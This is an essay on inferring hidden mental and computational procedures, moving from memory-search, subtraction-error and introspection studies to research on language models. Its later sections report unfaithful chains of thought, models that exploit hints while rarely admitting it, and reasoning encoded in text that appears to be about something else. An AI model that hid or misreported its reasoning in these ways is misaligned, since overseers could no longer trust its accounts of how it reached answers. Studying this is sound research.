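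If 1/v is 40 ms, then on average both systems finish one item at 40 ms and the other at 80 ms. Every possible pair of finishing times is also as likely in one system as in the other, so no record of when each item finishes, however long, could distinguish them.

The argument extends to longer series if the parallel system always divides the full rate v equally among the remaining items. The last column below is for the kind of parallel system that Sternberg had excluded, in which every item keeps the rate v however many there are. Such a system's average time for n items is (1/v)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n).

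| Items in memory | Serial (ms) | Parallel, shared capacity (ms) | Parallel, no slowing (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| 3 | 120 | 120 | 73 |
| 4 | 160 | 160 | 83 |
| 5 | 200 | 200 | 91 |
| 6 | 240 | 240 | 98 |

Sternberg's straight line therefore fits the second and third columns equally well. In a review, *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, Townsend (1990) wrote that such a line is primarily evidence of limited capacity, which might result from processing items one at a time or from sharing capacity among items processed at the same time. A flat line is more informative, because a serial system could produce one only by speeding up every comparison in exact proportion to the number of items, which few people find plausible.

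Many psychologists kept treating a rising line as evidence of a serial search, often because they thought a serial search was the simpler explanation. Townsend doubted that it was always simpler. In some tasks the line becomes nearly flat with practice. A parallel system could change in this way by gaining capacity, but a serial system would have to become a different kind of system. He also warned that if researchers agree to call a process serial because they can't tell whether it is serial or parallel, they soon forget that the label was only a convention.

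### Experiments that separate the two

Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, call serial and parallel models "shockingly hard to tell apart". They recommend considering three other properties together: when the system stops, whether its comparisons affect one another, and how much capacity it has. Later experiments vary something other than the number of items, so that limited capacity does not interfere with the test.

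One design keeps two items in memory and slows down each comparison separately, for instance by making an item sound similar to the test item. Suppose that a comparison takes 40 ms normally and 60 ms when slowed, and that the person has to complete both:

| Comparisons slowed | Serial (ms) | Parallel, each at its own speed (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 | 40 |
| One | 100 | 60 |
| Both | 120 | 60 |

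In the serial system, each slowing adds 20 ms. In the parallel system, the person waits for the slower comparison, so the second slowing adds nothing. If the times vary from trial to trial, the second slowing adds something, but less than the first. Townsend and others proved that this holds for parallel systems in general when the comparisons are independent and all have to finish.

The shared-capacity system in the earlier table would look serial on this test. A clerk takes the same total time to fill in two forms whether she completes one before starting the other or keeps switching between them. Either way, making one form 20 minutes longer adds 20 minutes to the total. The design assumes that slowing one comparison does not affect the other, but when they share capacity, the slower comparison takes capacity from the other for longer.

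Experimenters in Belgrade applied a more sensitive version of this test to Sternberg's task. Five participants each did thousands of trials with two made-up words in memory, and the experimenters compared whole distributions of times as well as averages. One participant's times fitted a serial search and another's a parallel one. The other three appeared to search serially when the test word came 0.7 seconds after the second memorised word, and in parallel when it came after two seconds. The experimenters regarded these differences as tentative, but if they had averaged the five participants' data, they would have concluded that everyone searched serially.

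In another design, every item is a target, and the person can answer as soon as they have found one. Extra targets don't change the response time if people compare the items one at a time, but they shorten it if people compare them in parallel without much loss of speed, because the person can answer when the fastest comparison finishes. Townsend judged that experiments of this type had mostly supported parallel processing. White et al. (2026) used this design to test whether people can recognise two written words at once. When people judged the colour of the words, a second target helped, which rules out the standard serial model. When they judged the meaning, a second target made them worse, which fits either the standard serial model or some parallel models with limited capacity. This design also can't distinguish the shared-capacity system from a serial one, because the system's first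 comparison finishes after 40 ms on average, however many targets there are.

Experiments on accuracy can separate procedures that these timing experiments cannot. An experimenter might show five items together for 200 ms, then each one alone for 200 ms. When the items appear together, a serial system has only about 40 ms for each, and a system that shares a fixed capacity has the equivalent of 40 ms, so both should make more mistakes. Two groups of researchers found support for parallel processing without this loss of accuracy. Both studied vision, however, and people may search their memories differently.

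An experimenter can also interrupt the process and examine the mistakes. A serial system works on one item at a time, so at most one should be half-finished when the display disappears. A parallel system may leave several half-finished, and the person may then mistake each of them for something similar. Such mistakes would expose the shared-capacity system, but Townsend acknowledges that they would not distinguish it from one that switches rapidly between items.

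### Pictures or sentences in the head

In 1978, the psychologist John Anderson argued that similar mimicry affects theories about mental images. Some psychologists thought that people store images in a form like a picture, and others, including Pylyshyn, thought that they store descriptions in a form more like sentences. Anderson reasoned that a theory has to specify both a form of storage and the processes that work on it, and that a change in the processes can make up for a change in the form.

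Suppose that a picture-like system turns a picture i into a new picture T(i). Suppose also that there is a translation f that gives every picture its own description, so that no two pictures share one and nothing is lost. A sentence-like system can then use the operation

T*(s) = f(T(f⁻¹(s))),

which translates a description s into a picture, does what the picture-like system would have done, and translates the result back. After any number of steps, the description will still correspond to the picture.

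Some of the strongest evidence that people use mental pictures came from a 1971 experiment by Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler. People had to decide whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles, and they took about one second longer for every 60 degrees between the drawings. This suggests that they turn a picture in their heads at a steady speed, but a system that stored statements such as "the long arm points to 30 degrees" could produce similar times by adding five degrees to every angle in each step. If each step took 80 ms, a 60-degree turn would take 960 ms and a 120-degree turn would take 1,920 ms. Anderson concluded that, without decisive physiological evidence, psychologists could not establish whether people use pictures or statements.

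Frederick Hayes-Roth and Pylyshyn replied in 1979. Hayes-Roth objected that the conditions for exact mimicry are much harder to meet than Anderson had suggested. A suitable translation may not exist, and a system that must translate in both directions at every step has more work to do. The extra work should lengthen its response times, unless we assume that translation takes almost no time.

Pylyshyn objected that Anderson's construction guarantees only weak equivalence, meaning the same answers but not necessarily the same steps. A system that translates statements into a picture, turns the picture and translates it back takes different steps from one that just turns a picture. He also thought the mimic explains less. A system that works on a list of statements could add 60 degrees in a single step, so nothing requires it to change angles five degrees at a time. The theorist chose the small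 steps to fit results that were already known.

Pylyshyn's argument is strongest when a theory has to explain many tasks with one set of basic operations. A theorist who can choose new steps and speeds for every experiment can match any set of response times. If a step has to run at the same speed in map scanning, rotation and every other task, one of the theories may fail. But the same restriction applies to the picture theory. A picture doesn't have to turn gradually either, since a computer can redraw it at a new angle without drawing the angles in between.

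### Faulty rules in children's subtraction

Mistakes can be more informative than times. Every correct method of subtraction gives the same answers, but faulty methods often give different ones. In 1978, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton divided the skill of subtraction into small procedures, such as finding the difference in one column or borrowing from the next, and wrote faulty versions of them. A computer could then work out which combination of correct and faulty procedures would produce a particular child's answers. They tried the technique on the tests of more than a thousand schoolchildren in Nicaragua.

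One common faulty subtraction rule is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. For 52 − 17, a child using this rule takes 2 from 7 to get 5, and 1 from 5 to get 4, and writes 45 instead of 35. The error comes from following the wrong rule exactly, not from carelessness.

The choice of problems determines whether a test can reveal the rule. The table compares this rule with two other faulty ones. In one, the child borrows ten for a column but forgets to take one from the next. In the other, the child subtracts correctly unless the top digit is zero, in which case the child copies the digit below.

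| Problem | Correct | Smaller from larger | Borrows but forgets to reduce | Copies the digit below a zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 − 17 | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| 52 − 17 | 35 | 45 | 45 | 35 |
| 53 − 17 | 36 | 44 | 46 | 36 |
| 40 − 26 | 14 | 26 | 24 | 26 |

A child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will get 58 − 17 right, because no column needs borrowing. The answer therefore doesn't show whether the child is using this procedure or the correct one. If half the problems in a test are of this kind, the child will score 50%, and a teacher may conclude that they half understand subtraction.

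A child who answers 45 to 52 − 17 has made a mistake, but the answer doesn't show which one. The child may have taken 2 from 7, or may have taken 7 from 12 and then forgotten to reduce the 5 in the tens column. Both give 5 in the units column. The problem 53 − 17 separates these two errors, because the first gives 44 and the second gives 46. The problem 40 − 26 separates both errors from the correct method, but a child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger gives the same answer as one who copies the digit below a zero. Together, the answers to 53 − 17 and 40 − 26 distinguish all four procedures in the table.

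This is a stronger result than a score, but it does not fully identify the procedure. A child who writes 5 for the units in 52 − 17 might first look for the larger digit and then subtract, or might count the steps between 2 and 7 regardless of which is on top. Some combinations of two faulty rules also give the same answers as a third. The method works best if the child keeps to one rule, but children often do not. Kurt VanLehn, who worked with Brown on a theory of where the faulty rules come from, found that many children who made consistent mistakes in one test made different ones in another a few days later.

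### When an average hides several procedures

Psychologists often average response times over children and trials. The result can be as misleading as averaging the answers 35 and 45 and concluding that the class thinks 52 − 17 is 40.

In 1972, Guy Groen and John Parkman proposed that young children add by starting from the larger number and counting on by the smaller. For 3 + 6, the child starts at 6 and counts "7, 8, 9". The time taken should then depend on the smaller number. First-graders, aged about six or seven, took roughly 400 ms longer for each unit of the smaller number. Adults took only about 20 ms longer, which is much too fast for counting. Groen and Parkman suggested that adults usually remember the answer but have to count on in about 5% of trials, because 5% of 400 ms is 20 ms. They already recognised that a mixture of procedures can make the average time increase in a straight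 line with the smaller number.

Robert Siegler tested in 1987 whether the children's line came from a mixture too. He gave addition problems to children in kindergarten and the first two years of school, and recorded the method for each problem as well as the time, partly by asking the children how they had done it. When he averaged the times over all trials, as earlier researchers had, the smaller number predicted them better than anything else did. By the usual standard, the model had passed. But the children had counted on from the larger number in only 36% of trials:

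| Method (% of trials) | Kindergarten | First grade | Second grade | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting on from the larger number | 30 | 38 | 40 | 36 |
| Remembering the answer | 16 | 44 | 45 | 35 |
| Counting out both numbers from one | 22 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Breaking the problem into easier parts | 2 | 9 | 11 | 7 |
| Guessing or not answering | 30 | 8 | 5 | 14 |

Most of the children used at least three of these methods. When Siegler separated the trials by method, the size of the smaller number accounted for 86% of the variation in times on trials where the children had counted on. It never accounted for more than 40% where they had used another method.

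A mixture of procedures can look like a single procedure. For example, suppose a child takes one second to start and one second for each count, but on half of the trials remembers the answer and takes only one second in total.

| Smaller number | Counting (s) | Remembering (s) | Average (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 3.0 |

The averages lie on a straight line with a slope of half a second. The child counts only half the time, and never as fast as two numbers per second, but a researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that the child always counts at that speed. The individual times would have shown the mixture, because when the smaller number is 4, the child takes either one second or five, never the three-second average.

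## Can a system's own account of its procedure be believed?

Siegler identified the children's methods partly by asking them how they had done each sum. Asking is the easiest way to find out about a hidden procedure, but the reply is another output of the system, and the experimenter still needs a reason to think that it describes the procedure the system used.

Suppose a manufacturer fits the lamp box with a small speaker that plays a recording after each press: "The box has added one to its total and divided by three." The recording is true if the box contains a stored count and false if it contains a three-place wheel, but it sounds the same either way. It would be evidence about the mechanism only if the mechanism controlled what the speaker played.

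### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people's explanations of their own choices often have little connection with how they made them. In one experiment, presented as a consumer survey, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was of the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, almost everyone denied it.

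Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people who are asked why they did something consider what would plausibly cause such a choice and cite that, rather than consulting a memory of the process. They cite a stocking's knit or sheerness because either is a more plausible reason for liking it than its place on a table. Such an explanation may be correct, but only in the way a stranger's guess may be.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this by comparing people's reports with strangers' guesses. Women read a long application for a job as a counsellor. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether the applicant had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee at her interview. The readers rated her on four qualities, then estimated how much each detail had influenced each rating. Other people, who had not seen the application, guessed what effect such details would have. In the table, a correlation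 of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Rating | Readers' reports and strangers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were right about intelligence, where everyone knows which details should count, but the strangers were just as accurate (0.98). For the other ratings, the readers' reports were almost worthless, and the strangers made mostly the same mistakes.

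Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that their studies did not show that people could never report such processes accurately. Critics later objected to their statistics, and researchers who reanalysed the job-application data concluded that the readers did have some access to their own processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the stocking case have mistaken what introspection is supposed to observe. A shopper might accurately remember that the last pair seemed softer, but be unable to observe that its position had made it seem so.

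### Reports made during a task

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends on how the researcher obtains it. They treated what a person says as data, like a response time or an eye movement, rather than as a direct observation of the person's thinking. The researcher therefore needs a theory of how the person came to say it.

According to their theory, people can report what they are attending to, which stays in short-term memory until something else replaces it. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head will probably attend to 315, which is 7 times 45, and later to the answer, 765. They can report both numbers. Someone adding 3 and 4 simply remembers 7, so there is no intermediate step to report. Practice can also make a step automatic, after which the person no longer attends to it. Ericsson and Simon therefore expected reports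 to be reliable under these conditions:

- The person attended to the information while doing the task.
- The person reports it at the time, or immediately afterwards.
- The researcher asks what the person is thinking, or remembers thinking, on that particular occasion. Requests for reasons, for a general method or for what the person would have done in other circumstances encourage guessing.
- The question does not suggest an answer. If a researcher asks "Did you use X as a subgoal?", a person can say yes without remembering anything. It is better evidence if the person mentions X unprompted while working.

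Most of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence came from reports that did not meet these conditions. In the stockings study, the effect of position was a pattern across the choices of 52 people. No shopper could have remembered it, because none had compared her choice with the one she would have made if the stockings had been arranged differently.

The two sides also disagree about an older experiment. In 1931, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to reach both. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and they typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint afterwards, even when he pressed them. Nisbett and Wilson counted this as a failure of introspection. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did mention the hint. Those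 who didn't mention it had experienced the solution as a single step and may never have held the hint in memory long enough to report it.

Reports made during a task can match behaviour very closely. In a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated a rule on each trial, and on all but 11 of 34,408 trials they put the card where they had said they would. This does not prove that they followed the rules they stated, since a different rule could send the cards to the same piles. But such a close match would be hard to explain if people invented their rules after acting.

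Later tests supported the preference for immediate reports. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, found substantial forgetting or fabrication in reports made afterwards on all four tasks they tried. But thinking aloud changed people's accuracy in two of the tasks, simple addition and a choice between gambles, and generally slowed them down. A running commentary may therefore be a good record of a process slightly different from the one people use when silent. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that reports made during a decision contained more material than later ones and gave more insight into the steps.

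### The text a language model writes before its answer

A large language model produces text a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the question and on everything the model has written so far. Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. It is more like thinking aloud than explaining an answer afterwards, and the model can use this text to work out the answer.

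A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer only through the written reasoning, and unfaithful when some of that influence bypasses it.

Researchers look for shortcuts with a hint test. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a cue added, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. *CRoS* (2026) sets out how to score the test. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly, and a hint towards a wrong answer makes it switch on 40 of them. If its reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence in 10 of those 40, the score is 25%. The other 60 questions don't count, because there was no influence to report.

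Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They gave models prompts with a built-in bias, for example towards an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The bias changed the models' answers, but their written reasoning did not mention it.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave six kinds of hint to reasoning models, which developers train specifically to write long chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought were longer than faithful ones, so length does not indicate faithfulness. When training by reward led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

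Young repeated the test on 12 openly available reasoning models, with 498 multiple-choice questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Across all the models, the rate was only 53.9% for hints that play on a model's tendency to agree with the user.

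These percentages depend on who decides what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The gap between the best and worst models is far larger, but a difference of a few points between two studies could come from the classification method alone.

### What a missing hint leaves open

Ericsson and Simon quoted the psychologist Karl Duncker's advice to rely on a protocol for what it contains and not for what it omits. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) makes a similar point about language models. A short text cannot record everything that influenced a computation spread over billions of numbers, so if it doesn't mention a hint, that may show only that the text is incomplete. The paper supports this with three kinds of evidence, mostly from small models.

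Researchers replaced all the reasoning with three dots in texts that had failed the hint test. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one setting. In those cases the reasoning had affected the answer, although it did not mention the hint.

They also had models write many chains of thought for the same question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the professor rose to about 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. The 90% figure is weaker support than it looks, because a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its chains would still have a chance of 1 − 0.87^16, or about 89%, of mentioning it at least once in 16. Someone who read a single chain from that model would usually find no mention of the hint. For hints hidden in formatting, the extra chains made little difference.

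Zaman and Srivastava's most important finding is that a hint can influence a model's answer through its written reasoning, even when that reasoning never mentions the hint. Suppose a professor's opinion that the answer is C leads a model to write three arguments for C without mentioning the professor, and then to choose C because of them. A reader would correctly learn how the model got from the arguments to the answer, but not why it wrote arguments for C and none for B. Zaman and Srivastava used a statistical method to separate this indirect influence from the hint's direct influence on the answer, and found that part of the hints' effect did pass through the written reasoning.

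Hint tests may also be unrepresentative, because a model needs no reasoning to copy an answer from a prompt. But if a calculation is too long for a model to complete while producing one piece of text, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) credits two studies from 2025 with observing that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. A developer worried about a plan too complicated for a model to make without notes can therefore learn more from the notes than the hint tests suggest.

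This argument shows that some of the reasoning has to be in the text, but it may not be in plain English. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt showed that models can encode reasoning steps in text that appears to be about something else. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites work from 2026 on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. A reader can't tell from the text alone which sentences the model needed to reach its answer.

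Asking a model afterwards what influenced its answer is even less reliable. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted sentences in models' reasoning, such as an instruction to avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had adopted his name. The planted sentences changed what the models wrote, but the models did not report this when asked.

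### Can a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

Nisbett and Bellows's comparison with strangers resembles one in research on language models. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes that a model introspects only if it gets information about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with equal or less computation.

The results so far are mixed, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports. Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models gave to those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. *Me, Myself,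 and π* (2026), however, concludes from a new set of tests that the leading models do have privileged access to their own ways of behaving.

A model can be clearly better than outsiders at predicting its own answers without observing anything inside itself. When asked to predict its answer to a question, it can start answering the question and report the result, which an outsider cannot do without a copy of the model. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that Binder's result fits this explanation.

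Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices by giving randomly generated weights to different features of the options. The models could then report the weights fairly accurately, and because the weights were random, common sense about what usually matters would not have helped. But the training may have stored facts about the weights along with the habit of using them, in which case the reports came from those stored facts rather than from any access to the decision process.

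### Planting a thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, tested a model's self-reports by changing its state and asking about the change. He recorded the model's activations, the lists of numbers it produces while processing text, just before it responded to a request such as "Tell me about dust". He then subtracted the average activations for other words, which left numbers that represent the concept of dust. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought into it, added those numbers to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything.

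A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent reply, reported an injected thought before saying the injected word, and identified the concept. With the best injection strength and location in the network, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Someone guessing from the prompt would hardly ever name the right word, so 20% is well above chance, though the model still failed in most trials.

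Lindsey checked some less interesting explanations:

- The injection might make the model say yes to anything. He injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and it said yes no more often.
- The injection might make the model want to talk about dust, and claiming to detect a thought would give it an excuse. He told the model that if it detected nothing, it could talk about any concept it liked. It still reported injected thoughts in 18% of 50 trials.
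- Any disturbance might produce a report. Random numbers did so in only 9 of 100 trials, although he had injected them at a much higher strength.

The models also described how the injected thoughts felt, but Lindsey had no way to check those descriptions and suspected that many were embellishments.

The success rate depends heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with an open model, Qwen-32B, and asked about them later. The model reported an injection in 0.3% of cases, but in 39.9% after it had read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Even when the model denied the injection, its activations contained signs of detection, though these signs faded in the last few layers. A denial is therefore no better evidence than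 Duncker's omissions.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Detecting an injection and identifying it are separate abilities. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) therefore scores them separately and finds that detection varies widely across 500 concepts. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect an anomaly without reliably identifying it.

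Singh and colleagues doubt that the models detect injections. In Lindsey's trials, a model's state was unusual whenever he had injected something and normal whenever he had not, so a model that detected only "something unusual" would have scored just as well. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept and injected nothing. Four open models frequently reported an injection in these trials too, even when told to distinguish the two cases. The researchers could not test Claude this way, because people outside Anthropic have no access to its activations.

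Singh and colleagues' other experiment supports the idea that a model may answer as an outsider would. In earlier work, researchers showed a model a series of sentences, each with a label calculated from the model's own activations, and the model learned to label new sentences correctly. This looked like knowledge of its internal state, but many of the sentences described right or wrong actions, and the labels largely followed that distinction. Singh and colleagues trained a simple program on the words alone, and it predicted one type of label as well as the model did. When they used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than if it had always given the most common label.

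The injection experiments are harder to explain in this way, because the prompt contains no clue to the planted word. Singh and colleagues accept that success in them requires access to something internal, but question whether the model represents its own state or merely reacts to it. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever its activations got too large would often be right without examining itself. They conclude that better scores could not settle the question without evidence about how the model is organised inside.

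## What is found when the inside can be examined?

When researchers can open a system or have built it themselves, they can compare a hypothesis inferred from its behaviour with what is inside. The hypothesis is often wrong or incomplete, but the evidence from inside also needs interpretation and can fit more than one explanation.

### Twenty million versions of a lobster's circuit

A small group of nerve cells in the lobster produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of cell repeatedly fire bursts in a fixed order. A physiologist who recorded similar rhythms in many lobsters might suppose that the cells and their connections were also similar.

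Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, tested this idea with a computer model of three cells, a pacemaker and two followers. Seven synapses, through which one cell inhibits another, joined the cells. They used five or six versions of each cell and five or six strengths for each synapse, ranging from no connection to one strong enough to control the receiving cell. They simulated every combination, which made 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits.

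In 4,047,375 of these circuits, or 20%, the cells fired in the right order. The researchers then applied a stricter test, based on recordings from 99 lobsters. They measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of a cycle and of each burst, and required every feature to be within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. Only 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, passed. These circuits included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from the lowest to the highest.

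The researchers also tried a closer match to one particular rhythm. They picked a circuit with a medium cycle length and found 633 circuits within 10% of it on all 15 features. Even in this group, most synapses varied over the whole range.

Someone who knew the circuit's general plan could infer something about the pacemaker and one synapse from a recording of the rhythm, but very little about the strength of any other synapse. The synapse from one follower to the other was above the third-lowest strength in only 0.1% of the circuits that passed, and it is weak in real animals too. Circuits with fast, medium and slow rhythms also had different versions of the pacemaker.

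All 20 million circuits have the same plan, so they differ in their settings more than in their procedure. They are also simulations, so the result shows what could produce the rhythm, not how much real lobsters vary. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models is the right way to find out how animals' circuits are built. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, therefore used living cells. They connected crab neurons, whose electrical properties varied severalfold, to a simulated partner. They got similar rhythms from very different neurons by adjusting the strength of the connection and one added current.

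### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition means adding two numbers and giving the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. On a clock face, where p is 12, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. An observer who saw a neural network do this perfectly might guess that it adds the numbers and subtracts p if the total is p or more, or that it has memorised a table of answers.

Neel Nanda and colleagues looked inside such a network in 2023. They had trained it on 30% of all the pairs of numbers below 113, and it also got the other pairs right, so a memorised table could not be the explanation. From its weights and activations they worked out that it places each number at an angle on several circles. It then combines the angles with the rules of trigonometry, such as

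cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

and gives the highest score to the answer whose angle matches the sum. The researchers checked this account by removing parts of the calculation and seeing whether performance changed as they expected.

Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that other networks solve the same task differently. They called Nanda's method the Clock and the other one the Pizza. Both can be followed on an ordinary clock face, using 9 + 5:

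- **Clock.** The number 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn and another 60 degrees, so the answer is 2.
- **Pizza.** The point halfway along a straight line between 9 and 5 is inside the face, in the direction of 210 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, so the answer is again 2.

The two methods give the same answers, but the Pizza method works less well for some pairs of numbers. If two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, the point halfway between them is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. A Pizza network compensates by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently, but it still gives the right answer a lower score for some pairs than for others. Zhong and colleagues used this variation as one of their tests. It appears in the scores but not in the answers, so someone who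 saw the scores could get a clue to the method without opening the network.

But the two methods may be versions of the same method. Gavin McCracken and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. According to this theorem, certain sets of remainders identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and leaves 3 when divided by 5. In a Pizza network with p = 59, one group of units repeats its response about every 3.93 numbers (59 divided by 15), so a unit that responds to a number also responds to the numbers four above and four below. In both kinds of network, each group of units narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and only one number is in all the sets.

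Zhong and colleagues were right that the networks differ in how they combine two angles, but the networks may still share a higher-level plan, as McCracken and colleagues claim. Whether the networks are strongly equivalent depends on which operations we treat as basic.

### How language models add

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59. When asked how it got 95, it describes the method taught in schools: 6 and 9 make 15, so write 5 and carry 1, and then 3, 5 and 1 make 9.

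The mistakes language models make seem to support the hypothesis that they carry when they add. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that the leading models make more mistakes as numbers get longer, mostly of two kinds. They shift one of the numbers sideways, or they get a borderline carry wrong, for example by carrying when a column adds up to 9 or failing to carry when it adds up to 10. These made up 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those of GPT-5 and 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The borderline errors largely fit a simple model in which each borderline column has the same independent chance p of going wrong, so a sum with n such columns is right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2%, a sum with ten such columns has an 82% chance of being right.

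Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, made of features that each respond to something recognisable, and followed how the features influence one another. They then checked their account by changing features in the real model. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer, adding roughly 36 to roughly 60 to get somewhere near 92. The other deals only with the last digits, and includes a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 and favours answers ending in 5. Together the routes give 95, and neither contains a separate step that carries a one.

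The model's description of its method does not match what the researchers found. They suggest that it learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, and learned to do arithmetic separately. Nisbett and Wilson thought people do something similar when they give a plausible reason for a choice.

The borderline errors are at least as easy to explain without a carrying rule as with one. Someone who carries by rule has no particular reason to find a total of 9 harder than a total of 8, but a system that roughly estimated the sum of the lower digits would have most trouble at the border between carrying and not carrying. However, researchers observed the mistakes and the two routes in different models.

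Other internal studies differ on how language models add. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues described arithmetic in several models as a "bag of heuristics", in which many units each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and together produce the answer. Another group found that models use wave-like features, with slow waves for the approximate size and fast ones for remainders such as odd or even. Both accounts resemble Anthropic's two routes. But *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) describes networks trained on five-digit addition as combining steps that people use: adding the two digits in a column, working out whether there is a carry, and passing it on. The researchers started from the human method and looked for those steps. According to *The Shape of Addition* (2026), when language models add several numbers, their internal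 states form a cluster for each digit of the answer, and each cluster is divided further by the carry coming into the column.

Finding information about carries inside a model does not show that the model uses it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied three versions of the openly available Olmo-3-7B, saved after successive stages of training. He trained simple programs called probes to read the carries from the activations of the first and last versions, and their accuracy was well above chance. He then tried to change a carry by transferring activations between paired sums, where one column received a carry in one sum but not in the other. If the model uses this information to carry, the digit in that column should change by one while the other digits stay the same.

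Transferring activations rarely produced the predicted answer. A method that learned which part of the activations to transfer produced it in 1 of 64 pairs for the first version of the model and 8 of 64 for the last. Copying the activations at a chosen place never did. It may be possible to extract the carries from the activations even though the model does not use them. Dalton points out that he may instead have changed the wrong places, or that the model may use carries in a form his methods could not change.

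Carries mattered more in the text the models wrote. Dalton blocked a model's access to parts of its own written working and measured how much its later predictions changed. After the final stage of training, blocking statements about carries changed the predictions more than blocking comparable random passages. A model may therefore use the school method when it writes out a sum and another method when it answers directly. Its description of its method would then be true on one occasion and false on another.

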